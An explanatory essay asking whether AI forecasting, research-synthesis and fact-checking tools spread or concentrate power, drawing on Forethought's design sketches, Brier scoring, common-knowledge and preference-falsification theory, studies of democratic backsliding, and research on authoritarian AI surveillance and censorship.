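# Do better AI tools for finding the truth benefit everyone or concentrate power?

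## The tools, and what it would mean for them to concentrate power

Collective epistemics is how well a society finds out what is true and acts on it. A country with excellent scientists can still be bad at it if their findings never reach lawmakers or if voters cannot tell the findings from advertising. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, splits the work into producing knowledge and communicating it. AI systems do a growing share of both. Some people expect cheap, accurate analysis to make governments and companies easier to check, while others expect those who can pay for the best analysis to increase their advantage over everyone else.

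An epistemic tool is any tool that helps its user form more accurate beliefs. Thermometers and encyclopedias qualify, but the disagreement is about AI tools that forecast events, summarise research or evaluate arguments.

A forecasting tool takes a question about the future and returns a probability. The startup FutureSearch sells one. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking it whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources.

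A research synthesis tool summarises the literature on a topic. Elicit, an AI research assistant, searches for academic papers on a user's question and summarises their findings. The approach also works on non-academic material. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is analysis of public material such as satellite pictures, records and social media. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes an automated version, in which a reader clicks on something a company or politician has done and gets a short account of the likely motives.

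Argument evaluation tools check claims and weigh the reasons for them. On the social network X, people can write a note correcting a misleading post, and X attaches the note once readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) reports that by late 2025 bots were writing some of these notes, though humans still had to approve them. It also proposes a button that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. The 2026 sketches propose a bolder tool that estimates how likely each side's explanation in a dispute is. If a hacked company blames a foreign state and its competitors blame an insider, for example, the tool might rate the first explanation 23% likely and the second 77%. Readers could see which evidence supports each explanation and enter different starting assumptions.

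### One query, step by step

Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and Alexander wanted to know if it would work. Nobody can score an answer to that without defining "work", so the first step is to make the question precise, which forecasters call operationalising it. The precise version asked whether respiratory infections would fall by half in the United States by 2040. Even this left some room for interpretation, and a human forecaster whom Alexander asked said 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording. Whoever chooses the wording therefore has some influence over the answer.

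The later steps differ from system to system. A well-documented example comes from the startup Cassi AI, whose system led the field in July 2026 on ForecastBench, a running test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. (A superforecaster is a person with a proven record among the most accurate forecasters in large tournaments.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the outline:

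1. The system generates sub-questions and search queries. For the colds question these might be whether anyone is close to a vaccine, or whether people would put up with a daily nasal spray.
2. It retrieves up-to-date material and filters out whatever is irrelevant or stale.
3. Several AI models each make a forecast from what is left.
4. Another model goes over their reasoning and produces the final number.

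Prediction markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. When a ForecastBench question comes from a prediction platform, Cassi's system also compares its own forecast with the price there, and if the two are far apart, a model can revise the forecast. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, report that this step made the system noticeably more accurate, which means some of its accuracy comes from human traders.

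The program that runs all this around the AI models is called a scaffold. It is unclear how elaborate a scaffold has to be. Elon Musk's company xAI gave its model the question, some search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight of its forecasts. In early 2026, this setup tied with Cassi's pipeline. This matters for who can have good forecasts, because a small firm can write a scaffold but only a few very rich firms can train a leading model.

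The information a tool can search also matters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system that uses earlier search results to guide later searches, found that forecast quality was closely related to search quality. Forethought's sketch of a future forecasting service includes the user's private data as a possible input. Two people could then pay for the same tool and ask it the same question, but one could get a better forecast because they had better data to give it.

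### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which comes from a paper on weather forecasting, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

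One forecast tells very little, so testers average over many. The squaring has a useful effect on that average. Suppose events of some type really happen with probability p, and a forecaster always says q. The average score comes to

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when q equals p, so the best policy is to state the true chance. For events that happen 80% of the time, saying 80% gives an average score of 0.16, while saying 95% gives about 0.18. No forecaster can average below the second term without finding evidence that separates the events that will happen from those that won't, and people disagree about how much of that evidence exists.

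ForecastBench now also publishes the Brier Index, which takes the square root of the average Brier score and flips the scale so that higher is better (Forecasting Research Institute, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8, though the two groups answered different questions.

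### Knowing more, and knowing more than the other side

A better score is an absolute gain, meaning the user knows more than before. A relative gain is an increase in how much the user knows compared with other people. The two are easy to confuse, and a tool can produce both at once.

Suppose a farmer wants to sell a field and retire, and a developer wants to buy it. The field is worth $300,000 if the government builds a railway station beside it and $100,000 if not. At first both put the chance at 50%, so both value the field at $200,000. It would sell for about that, and any profit afterwards would be luck. Then each of them gets a forecasting tool. The farmer's free tool raises her estimate to 60%, while the developer's expensive one raises his to 90%. The government later builds the station.

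Both of them know more than they did. The farmer's Brier score has improved from 0.25 to 0.16, and the developer's from 0.25 to 0.01. But they used to be equally ignorant, and now their estimates differ by 30 percentage points. She values the field at $220,000 and he values it at $280,000. If he buys it for $230,000, she gets $30,000 more than she would have accepted before, but the field is worth $50,000 more than he pays, on the best evidence available. If the evidence had pointed the other way, he wouldn't have bought it. Over many such fields, the farmers sell the ones that get stations and keep the rest.

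The gap is an information asymmetry, which means that one party to a deal or contest knows something relevant that the other does not. The example also shows the difference between the private value of information, which is its worth to the person who holds it, and its social value, which is what it adds to everyone's combined welfare. The forecast was worth up to $60,000 to the developer, but it added nothing to the two parties' combined wealth, and he had to pay for the tool. It would have had social value if, for example, it had stopped somebody from building a barn on the site of the station car park.

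With a public forecast of 90%, the price would have settled near $280,000 and the developer would have lost his advantage. The forecast would also have been common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The developer could hardly have bluffed by calling the station a fantasy, because he would have known that the farmer had seen the same number. Forethought expects effects of this kind to be important if many people have access to similar analyses. A wary farmer might have achieved something similar alone by treating the developer's offer as a sign that the station was likely and asking for more.

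### Power for users, power for suppliers

Power concentrates when a smaller group gains more of the control over decisions that affect everybody. A profit on one field doesn't do that by itself. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described the extreme case to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, as one where elections continue and most people are getting richer, but a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else hears. Milder cases are more familiar, such as a ministry that always knows more than the parliament meant to supervise it.

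User advantage is the power that people, including a tool's developer, gain by having better epistemic tools than their rivals. It becomes a serious worry if it compounds, with the profit from one forecast paying for a better one next time. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this "epistemic power concentration" and describes people with the best tools turning their lead into financial or political success, which keeps them in the lead. How much the rich gain depends largely on whether spending more on each query keeps improving accuracy. If returns fall off quickly, an $8 forecast is nearly as good as an $8,000 one, and the rich gain little.

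Supplier control is the power someone gains by building or running an epistemic tool that many others rely on. If the farmer and the developer use the same tool, the developer loses his advantage, but one company now sets both their estimates. If that company also bought land, it could lower the estimate from 90% to 60% for fields it wanted. It might manage this just by wording the question slightly differently or filtering sources more strictly, without falsifying a number.

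Giving everyone the same tool is about the best way to reduce user advantage, but it is also the surest way to create supplier control. Supplier control requires only that people trust the tool, even if it isn't any good. In trust lock-in, an early, widely trusted tool stays dominant even though it doesn't deserve the trust. Forethought thinks the more likely route to this is undramatic, in which a mediocre product arrives first and commercial incentives lead it to recommend itself over its rivals.

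Scoring forecasts gives some protection, but less than one might hope. If a supplier lowered one forecast in a thousand from 90% to 60%, and the event then happened, its average Brier score would worsen by only 0.00015, which no customer would notice. Literature summaries and verdicts on arguments are harder to check than forecasts, because no later event settles whether they were right. Forethought accordingly treats trust lock-in as the central danger for tools that judge misinformation, and worries that nobody can reliably tell whether a conceptual argument clarifies an issue or is merely satisfying.

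### Is accuracy safe to maximise?

People who build these tools would like to ignore who buys them, in what order and at what price. They could do so if accuracy were safe to maximise, meaning that more accuracy is good whoever gets it first. This claim is much stronger than the claim that the tools will do more good than harm. A single realistic case in which a better-informed user leaves the world worse off refutes it, and its defenders could then say only that such cases are rare.

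Few people who have thought about it seem to hold the strong version. Someone who had just started work on such a tool opened the forum discussion *How might better collective decision making backfire*. Their intuition was that the goal is "about as robustly positive as it gets", and they asked for reasons to doubt it before putting in a lot more effort. Replies gave plenty, including that unscrupulous people may gain most because they have more methods open to them. Forethought wants people to build these tools but calls them double-edged. It thinks they are most likely to help if many people have them, and describes its view that they will do good overall as a judgement call.

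There are roughly four positions on what will happen.

- Shared knowledge spreads power, because people who understand their own interests are harder to rule against them, as *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* argues.
- Better knowledge concentrates power, because those who can afford the strongest foresight will use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else.
- It depends on which tools people build, in what order, and who adopts them when, which is how Forethought sees it.
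- Little will change, either because trained humans already forecast about as well as anyone can, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect for geopolitics, or because the public will ignore good forecasts as it ignores good experts, which is Alexander's fear.

People who hold these views often accept the same facts about what the tools can do. They part on the following points.

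- How much accuracy is left to gain. If the floor in the Brier formula is close, no buyer can get far ahead of anyone.
- Whether the extra accuracy has social value or mainly moves money and influence around. Financial markets offer a test, through price informativeness: how well market prices predict what they are meant to reflect, such as future company earnings.
- Whether gaps in access close as prices fall, or widen because each win pays for the next tool.
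- How many people need a tool before it restrains anybody. Automated OSINT might do its work in the hands of a few journalists, while a public record of who tells the truth does most of its good only if people widely use and trust it.
- Whether voters, courts and legislatures act on what they learn.
- Whether users can tell a tool that deserves their trust from one that is merely popular, and whether they can leave it once they have.

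## The case that shared knowledge spreads power

A would-be autocrat needs voters, officials, judges and soldiers to help, or at least to stay out of the way. Many of them would refuse if they understood the plan and expected others to refuse with them. Optimists about epistemic tools think AI can give people both kinds of knowledge.

Rose Hadshar makes the argument most directly in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026. She wrote it in half an hour and deliberately argued only one side, expecting others to supply the opposite case. She argues that control of information has mattered a great deal in past coups and in the decline of democracies. She expects it to matter even more in future, because AI will probably let people understand far more than they could before. She also likes that people can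 build tools without waiting for a government or an AI company to change its policy. Forethought's design sketches describe what they might build.

### Making honesty pay

Politicians lie when they expect to gain more from the lie than they lose by it. Several of Forethought's proposed tools would make lying less worthwhile by making claims easier to check. A reliability tracker would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each type. Provenance tracing would let a reader follow a claim back through its citations to the original data. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's track record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. That may be too much for one voter, but it is very little per person if thousands of people use the result.

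Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from people behaving better because others can check on them. It describes two equilibria, meaning patterns that last because each person does best by going along with them. In a high-honesty equilibrium, lies are rare and people disapprove of them, so a suspicious statement is worth investigating and people usually do best by being honest. In a low-honesty equilibrium, everyone expects lies and liars face few consequences, so people keep lying.

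In an invented example, a lie is worth 10 points to a minister, and journalists catch one lie in ten. If she would lose 50 points when exposed, her expected loss is 5 and she lies. If a tool raises the chance of exposure to 30%, her expected loss rises to 15 and she tells the truth. But in a cynical country, where she would lose only 5 points, she lies even if the tool catches her every time. Better detection therefore helps much more in keeping a society honest than in reforming one that has stopped caring about lies. Forethought thinks a society can more easily move from one equilibrium to the other while a new technology is changing how people deal with each other. That may be right, but voters, editors or courts would still have to impose the penalty.

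Automated open-source intelligence (OSINT) would extend the scrutiny from what people say to what they do. Good analysis of motives is expensive today, which gives intelligence agencies and large organisations an advantage. Forethought expects cheaper analysis to reduce that advantage. But the most important facts are often private, and cheaper analysis gives people more reason to choose carefully what they reveal. Forethought's best guess is that there is still a lot of room for improvement using public material, though it says it isn't confident.

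### Why an early lead might grow

In *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, Forethought also argues that good epistemics reinforce themselves, because people with better information and tools can more easily tell which information and tools to trust. It cites the Scientific Revolution as an example. AI adds other feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on older models' output, so accurate models make accurate successors more likely. Early products also shape what customers expect, which affects what companies can sell them later.

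Unfortunately, the same process works in reverse. A cult that persuades its members to cut off their families gets rid of the people most likely to correct them. In the past, pushing far in either direction took a lot of human effort, and people had time to adapt. Forethought thinks AI will weaken both limits. It suggests that the downward spiral might be stronger, although some tools favour the honest side because provenance is hard to fake.

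So the argument gives people a reason to care which tools arrive first, but no reason to expect the good spiral rather than the bad one. One reader replied that motivation may be the larger problem. People who feel threatened often use beliefs to show which side they are on, and a fact-checking tool won't help them much if they aren't trying to find out what's true.

### Knowing what other people know

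The most distinctive part of the optimistic case is about common knowledge. The political scientist Michael Chwe explains why it matters in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015). Millions of people might each be willing to join a march if a million others did. They might all march or all stay at home, and either outcome would confirm what everyone expected. To get them to join, an organiser has to make the march common knowledge.

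The same problem can determine whether officials obey an illegal order. Suppose a president tells 100 officials to throw away ballots from opposition districts. Each will refuse only if they expect at least 60 others to refuse, because a small group of rebels would lose their jobs. Privately, 90 of them object, but they haven't dared to tell each other, and each guesses that only 40 will refuse. So all 100 obey, and the order looks popular to anyone watching.

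Now suppose a trusted tool counts the objectors and publishes the total, 90. Each objector learns that 89 others object, and knows that the others have learned it too. If each takes the others' objections as a sign that they will refuse, all 90 refuse, even though nobody has become braver or changed their mind about the order.

It matters that the count is public. If the tool told each official the number privately, an objector would know that 89 colleagues agreed with her. But she would assume that they still expected only 40 refusals and would obey, so she would obey too. Chwe describes a small real-world parallel from a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, where Eric Arias tested a radio drama against domestic violence. The drama had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it alone at home on a CD, but it did have an effect when the village played it over a loudspeaker or at community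 meetings.

The count doesn't have to be very accurate, because any published figure of 61 or more is enough for each objector to count on the 60 companions she needs. But the objectors have to trust it, and whoever runs the tool could save the president's order by cutting the figure by a third, to 60.

Even an honest count of objectors might fail, because an official can object to an order and still carry it out. If all the officials suspect that the others will lose their nerve, they will all obey. Counting conditional pledges would be safer, with each official promising to refuse if 60 others promise the same. Chwe describes a similar design in Callisto, a system then under development for reporting sexual assault. A survivor could upload evidence that would go to the authorities only if someone else reported the same person, so nobody had to be the only accuser.

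There is good reason to think that people misjudge each other in this way. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls it preference falsification when people publicly support something they privately dislike. In his model, a person's private view x runs from 0, for someone wholly behind the government, to 1, for someone wholly behind the opposition. S is the share of people she expects to side openly with the opposition. She joins them if

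F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F and f are the social rewards for supporting the opposition and the government, and each grows with the number of people on that side. N is her satisfaction from being true to herself, which grows as her public position gets closer to her private one. When S rises, the left-hand side grows and the right-hand side shrinks, so people with milder objections join in. That raises S again and brings in people with even milder objections. This is how a government can look safe for years and then lose its support within weeks.

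Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even the revolutionaries. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran's later article *Now out of Never* makes a similar argument about Eastern Europe in 1989, where people misled everyone, including themselves, by hiding their dislike of their governments.

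This is a problem for some of the proposed tools. An AI system that read Iranian newspapers and speeches in 1977 would probably have reached the same conclusion as the CIA, because people were hiding their real views in public. In the example of the 100 officials, a tool that relied on their public statements might well have reported 40 likely refusals. If people had trusted it, the mistake would have become common knowledge and the president would have been safer than before. To find the 90, the tool would need something closer to a secret ballot, and officials would have to believe it was secret.

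Coups work in a similar way. Singh's *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination problem among officers, most of whom want to end up on the winning side. The book draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to a review in Australian Outlook, the plotters win by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. Singh told WNYC Studios that plotters usually claim control before they have it, but that the claim can make itself true. The bluff would be much harder if officers could check which units had really moved.

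Plotters can't always create this impression, even with a television station. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that several coups have failed even though the plotters held the national broadcaster, including Turkey's in 2016. This is mildly encouraging for the optimists because it suggests that broadcasting one false claim isn't always enough.

But accurate information helps whichever side has more support among the people who must act, and those people may not share the public's views. If most officers want a coup, a trusted count of their views will help them carry it out. If 90 of the 100 officials had secretly liked the president's order, publishing that number would have isolated the ten who didn't.

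### The ways democracies decline

Hadshar argues that if everyone correctly understood their own interests, several of the usual ways to dismantle a democracy would stop working. She takes her list from Riedl, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, who compared 15 countries. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of a democracy by the people it elected, and they found four routes:

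- Legislative capture: a leader with a disciplined majority passes laws that weaken the courts, the media and the opposition. This is the most common route, and the examples include Hungary, India and Turkey.
- Plebiscitary override: a popular leader without a majority uses referendums to get around the legislature, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela.
- Executive power grab: a leader simply takes powers that belong to others. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, closed parliament in 2021.
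- Elite collusion: politicians from rival parties share out offices and protect each other from voters and prosecutors, as they did in Guatemala.

Legislative capture and plebiscitary override both need a majority, and Hadshar thinks a majority that saw its own interests would rarely vote its power away. The argument is most convincing for legislative capture, because this kind of power grab is hard to notice. Riedl and colleagues describe governments that start with dull changes to parliamentary procedure, or hide a harmful clause in a long, otherwise harmless bill. Opposition parties are slow to unite because they aren't sure that democracy is in danger. By the time everyone is sure, often after about a decade, there are fewer ways left to resist. A tool that could read a 600-page bill overnight and explain who gains from clause 412 would help early, when it could do the most good.

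Knowledge looks less useful where voters can already see what is happening. Chávez campaigned on a promise to call a referendum on writing a new constitution, and he called it after he won. Hadshar allows that concentrated power may sometimes really serve the majority, and many voters in a divided country may think that it does. The interests of a leader's allies matter too. In 2007 Chávez lost a referendum on letting presidents stand for re-election indefinitely, partly because he had left out mayors and governors, which gave his local allies little reason to bring out their voters. Two years later he included them and won, and those allies seem to have understood their interests well both times.

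An executive may not need public ignorance to seize power. Saied acted in full view. Judges ruled against him and he ignored them, while the army backed him and many Tunisians were too disgusted with their politicians to defend parliament. Hadshar accepts that a strong enough executive could present people with a fait accompli, but she asks why they would have failed to see it coming and organise against it. Kuran's work suggests that they may see it coming but not know whether anyone will stand with them. A trusted count of how many people would do so could help if the army or the civil service were divided, but not if the army was content to obey.

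Hadshar also concedes that leaders could still collude with powerful private interests against the public. Informed voters can punish this at an election if they have someone else to vote for. In Guatemala, the elite banned the main opposition parties from the presidential race, then grew overconfident and competed among themselves. That let a little-known anti-corruption candidate, Bernardo Arévalo, win in 2023. Better forecasts might have warned the elite about Arévalo in time, helping them more than the voters.

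### How many people need the tools?

A common objection is that these benefits depend on nearly everyone using the tools, and most people won't bother. Forethought agrees that most people won't seek them out. Hadshar accepts the objection for provenance tracing and reliability tracking, but she thinks other tools could work with only a few users. Her examples are journalists using automated OSINT, lawyers and economists giving better advice, and a handful of important decision-makers avoiding serious mistakes. She adds that forecasting tools for elites could be misused.

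Forethought compares this to weather satellites, which improve everyone's forecasts although almost nobody looks at the satellite data. The comparison works well for plain facts but less well for resistance. People can take an umbrella without caring whether their neighbours have seen the forecast, but an official who is thinking of refusing an order cares very much what her colleagues have seen. The tools don't have to reach everybody, but their findings have to reach everyone whose cooperation the resistance needs. That is at most 100 people in the ballot example and millions in an election.

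Friesen and Riedl (2025), in *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding*, provide a way to test Hadshar's reply. They collected 1,170 attacks on democracy in 14 countries and recorded who resisted and what happened. Governments carried out about 71% of the attacks in full and 18% in part, and opponents fully blocked or reversed the remaining 11%. The authors scored each outcome from 0, for an attack that went ahead in full, to 1, for one that failed completely. They then estimated how much the score rose when each group went from no resistance to the maximum:

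| Who resisted | Rise in the blocking score |
|---|---|
| Judges | 0.52 |
| Civil servants, including soldiers who refused orders | 0.32 |
| Legislators | 0.28 |
| Domestic civil society groups | 0.17 |
| Citizens, mainly through protest | 0.09 |

At first sight, this strongly favors narrow adoption. The most effective resistance came from small groups of people in the right jobs, and in the 114 most severe attacks only judges and civil servants made a statistically significant difference. Judges also resisted more when civil society groups were active, probably because courts can rule only on cases that somebody brings. A few lawyers with excellent research tools might therefore achieve a lot.

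The figures are correlations, though, and judges may resist most when they already expect to win. The figures also measure what people did, not what they knew. A judge who owes her job to the ruling party, or expects to lose it, may understand the situation completely and still do nothing. Hadshar argues that courts and legislatures respond to public opinion, so a better-informed public would make them bolder. This is plausible, but the study gives it only limited support, because judges were no more likely to resist when there were protests.

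The ruling party's share of seats seems to matter more. Friesen and Riedl found at least some judicial resistance to 27% of attacks when the ruling party lacked a majority, 14% when it had one, and only 5% when it held two-thirds of the seats. Resistance from civil society groups also became less effective. Going from no resistance to the maximum raised the predicted blocking score from 0.24 to 0.48 against a minority government, but by only about 0.05 against one with a supermajority.

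So Hadshar's reply is fairly convincing while the legislature is still contested, but much less so afterwards. In Hungary and Serbia, the ruling parties won supermajorities at elections and then rapidly pushed through legal changes during their first terms. Better tools for lawyers would have come too late to prevent this. Millions of voters would have had to foresee the changes and care enough to vote against them.

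## The case that better knowledge concentrates power

A ruling party, a bank or a lobbying firm can buy the same tools as the journalists and lawyers who watch it, and can usually afford better ones. One such advantage might not matter much on its own, but pessimists worry about a feedback loop in which each win lets these organizations buy better tools. Forethought calls this loop epistemic power concentration.

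Forethought itself is only "somewhat worried" about this loop. It worries more about trust lock-in and about powerful tools that mislead people in ways nobody can detect. But it also warns, in its sketches of forecasting and planning tools, that the rich could get richer if spending more on computation keeps producing better results. A small model shows how much the outcome depends on that condition.

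### Two firms that reinvest

Suppose a large investment firm starts with a forecasting budget of $100 million and a small one starts with $10 million. Each firm spends its whole budget every year, and the money its forecasts bring in becomes the next year's budget.

With constant returns, every dollar the firm spends brings in $1.20. With diminishing returns, the first few million dollars buy the most valuable forecasts and each further million adds less. For example, a budget of B million dollars might bring in 12√B million. After a year, the large firm then has $120 million in either case, but the small firm has $12 million with constant returns and $38 million with diminishing returns.

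| Budget in $ million | Constant returns, large firm | Constant returns, small firm | Diminishing returns, large firm | Diminishing returns, small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| After 1 year | 120 | 12 | 120 | 38 |
| After 2 years | 144 | 14 | 131 | 74 |
| After 5 years | 249 | 25 | 142 | 132 |
| After 10 years | 619 | 62 | 144 | 144 |

With constant returns, the large firm stays ten times as rich as the small one, and the gap between them grows from $90 million to $557 million. With diminishing returns, the ratio of their wealth falls to its square root each year, from 10 to 3.2, then 1.8, then 1.3, and after ten years the two firms are almost equally rich.

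More generally, if a budget of B brings in kBᵃ, a lead of R times becomes a lead of Rᵃ times a year later. The k cancels out, so making forecasts more profitable for both firms doesn't change the ratio. The lead stays the same if a is 1, shrinks if a is smaller, and grows if a is larger. If a is 1.1, a tenfold lead becomes about 41-fold in five years.

Because a describes returns in money, not in accuracy, those returns can stay high even if accuracy levels off as spending rises. This can happen when people compete for the same prize. If two developers bid for the same fields, the one with slightly better forecasts can pick the good ones and leave the other to overpay for the rest, so a tiny improvement in accuracy may be worth a lot. Elections are an even clearer case, since a party that wins by 1% can get the whole government. However, the model leaves out the chance that the small firm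 buys last year's best tool for very little, or that the large firm makes an expensive mistake.

### What feeds the loop

With planning tools, more spending on computation could keep improving results for a long time. Forethought has sketched an automated scenario planner that would simulate a situation hundreds of times, with AI models playing the people involved, and flag the points where a small push could change the outcome. A health ministry could use it to prepare for an epidemic, but a faction that wanted to take over a political party could also use it to find the four delegates whose votes matter most. A richer faction could pay to explore more plans. Forethought also warns about this kind of scheming, including illegal forms of it.

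Private data also helps, and an organisation collects more of it just by growing. A supermarket chain can give a forecasting tool the sales records of a thousand stores without paying specially to collect them.

Large organisations will probably be the first to benefit much from these tools. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users, because the tools may take a lot of time to use well and a lot of computation to run. Until prices fall, most of the public would benefit only indirectly, for example through forecasts in search results or news stories that draw on automated open-source intelligence. How much this matters depends on how long prices stay high and whether early users gain a lasting advantage in the meantime.

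AI-driven development could make the whole loop faster. At present, people have to design, code and test each tool. As AI takes over this work, Forethought expects that anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. If each tool also helped to develop its successor, a might rise above 1. Automation would also remove an advantage that well-meaning organisations have today. Building a good misinformation tracker now takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, and Forethought thinks responsible organisations tend to have more of both. With automation, it would mainly take computing power, which anybody with money can buy.

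Differences in skill add to the advantage that money gives. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that AI multiplies what people can already do. An expert can use it to do sophisticated work faster, while someone with little education gets useful answers but not much more ability to question them. A tool could therefore help everyone and still widen the gap between experts and people with less education. Lund and Teel argue this from theory and don't measure the gap. They also accept that cheap legal, medical and financial analysis benefits people who could never afford a professional.

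### What rulers don't know

Frightened people don't tell their rulers the truth, so the more a ruler relies on fear, the less he knows about who really supports him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, uses the dilemma to explain why authoritarian governments set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read. They want to know what the public thinks, but they don't want the public to know it, because people who discovered how many others were angry might act together.

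Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words, such as the fact that a lorry is about to drive home half empty. The political scientist James C. Scott later studied how states try to make society legible by reducing it to categories officials can count and compare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) cites his warning that these simplified categories conflict with local knowledge and with how people actually behave.

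This ignorance causes bad government, but it also protects people. A ruler who can't tell which villages are disloyal can't punish only those villages, and a ministry that can't run every business has to leave some decisions to the owners. If AI removed the ignorance, it would also remove the protection. The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted roughly this in 2018. As Farrell summarises it, concentrating all information in one place was the great handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, but machine learning could make it a decisive advantage for dictatorships now.

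In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) explain the economics with an imagined café chain that has a headquarters and local managers. If only the manager can know what her neighbours like to eat, the chain does best when she owns the café. She will put more effort into learning their tastes, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. AI changes this by turning some of her knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and by letting headquarters deal with many more cafés at once.

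In their model, once the knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to produce more than local ownership if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

N is the number of cafés and K is the number headquarters can keep track of. λ is how many times as valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get on her own. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make a manager's effort six times as valuable to meet the condition if headquarters can follow only 20 cafés. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a gain of just over 20% is enough.

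Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about a half to a third. These examples show that information technology can help a central office take over local decisions, though big chains had other advantages, such as bulk buying. They don't show that a government could run an economy. Hayek was writing about knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?* infers that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that some knowledge, especially about rare cases, will still be hard to capture, but they expect its share of the economy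 to shrink.

A state can have its own version of the two-firm loop. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how surveillance data improves AI, which improves surveillance, which produces more and better data. The paper adds that repression can also harm innovation directly, so the state may be weakening its economy while it improves its surveillance.

### Feeding rulers their own mistakes

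Political data is less reliable than a shop's sales records because the people who supply it have reasons to lie. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI may therefore make autocrats more confident without making them better informed. In China, for example, some officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the poverty figures. An AI system given those figures would have reported a success, even though the villagers then became poor again.

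The mistakes can also reinforce themselves. If the police train a system on past arrests, it will direct them to the groups they already suspect, and the new arrests will seem to prove it right. This happens in democracies too, but there the victims can protest, journalists can investigate and voters can remove the government. An autocrat has silenced most of the people who could tell him the system is wrong.

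Farrell later called these arguments "plausibility claims" and pointed to the political scientist Eddie Yang for a proper test. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a Chinese company's own model for detecting politically sensitive content. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censors less accurately where there has been more repression, especially during political crises. People who censor themselves don't give the system examples of what they would say if they were angry enough to speak openly. Adding more data from China barely improved accuracy, but adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers improved it considerably, so free speech abroad can make censorship in China more effective.

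In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the activist and former Hong Kong legislator Law (2026) reports that outside data doesn't fully make up for the loss, partly because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that foreigners don't. Human censors still judge the doubtful cases. When protesters against the Covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, filters had no forbidden phrase to catch.

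Even an accurate system for finding individual dissidents can flag far more innocent people than real threats, because real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can then either ignore the list or harass thousands of loyal citizens and turn some of them into opponents. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the system would miss more of the real threats.

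Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the point when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. At 99.99% accuracy, the same scan would flag about 100 innocent people, and a police force could check a list of 110 by hand. Cheap AI analysis might also do the checking, although it could repeat the first system's mistakes. Rulers would still have to choose between the two kinds of error, but the tradeoff might be much less severe.

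Yang's result covers only what people post in public, and the state can see more than that. Law describes a WeChat user whose private message to a colleague, a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality, never arrived. People tell friends, and now chatbots, things they would never post. A government with access to those conversations would have much better data until people learned to be careful there too. A leader who is still dismantling a democracy is in an even better position, because he starts with data from people who have been speaking freely, and it gets worse only as he frightens them.

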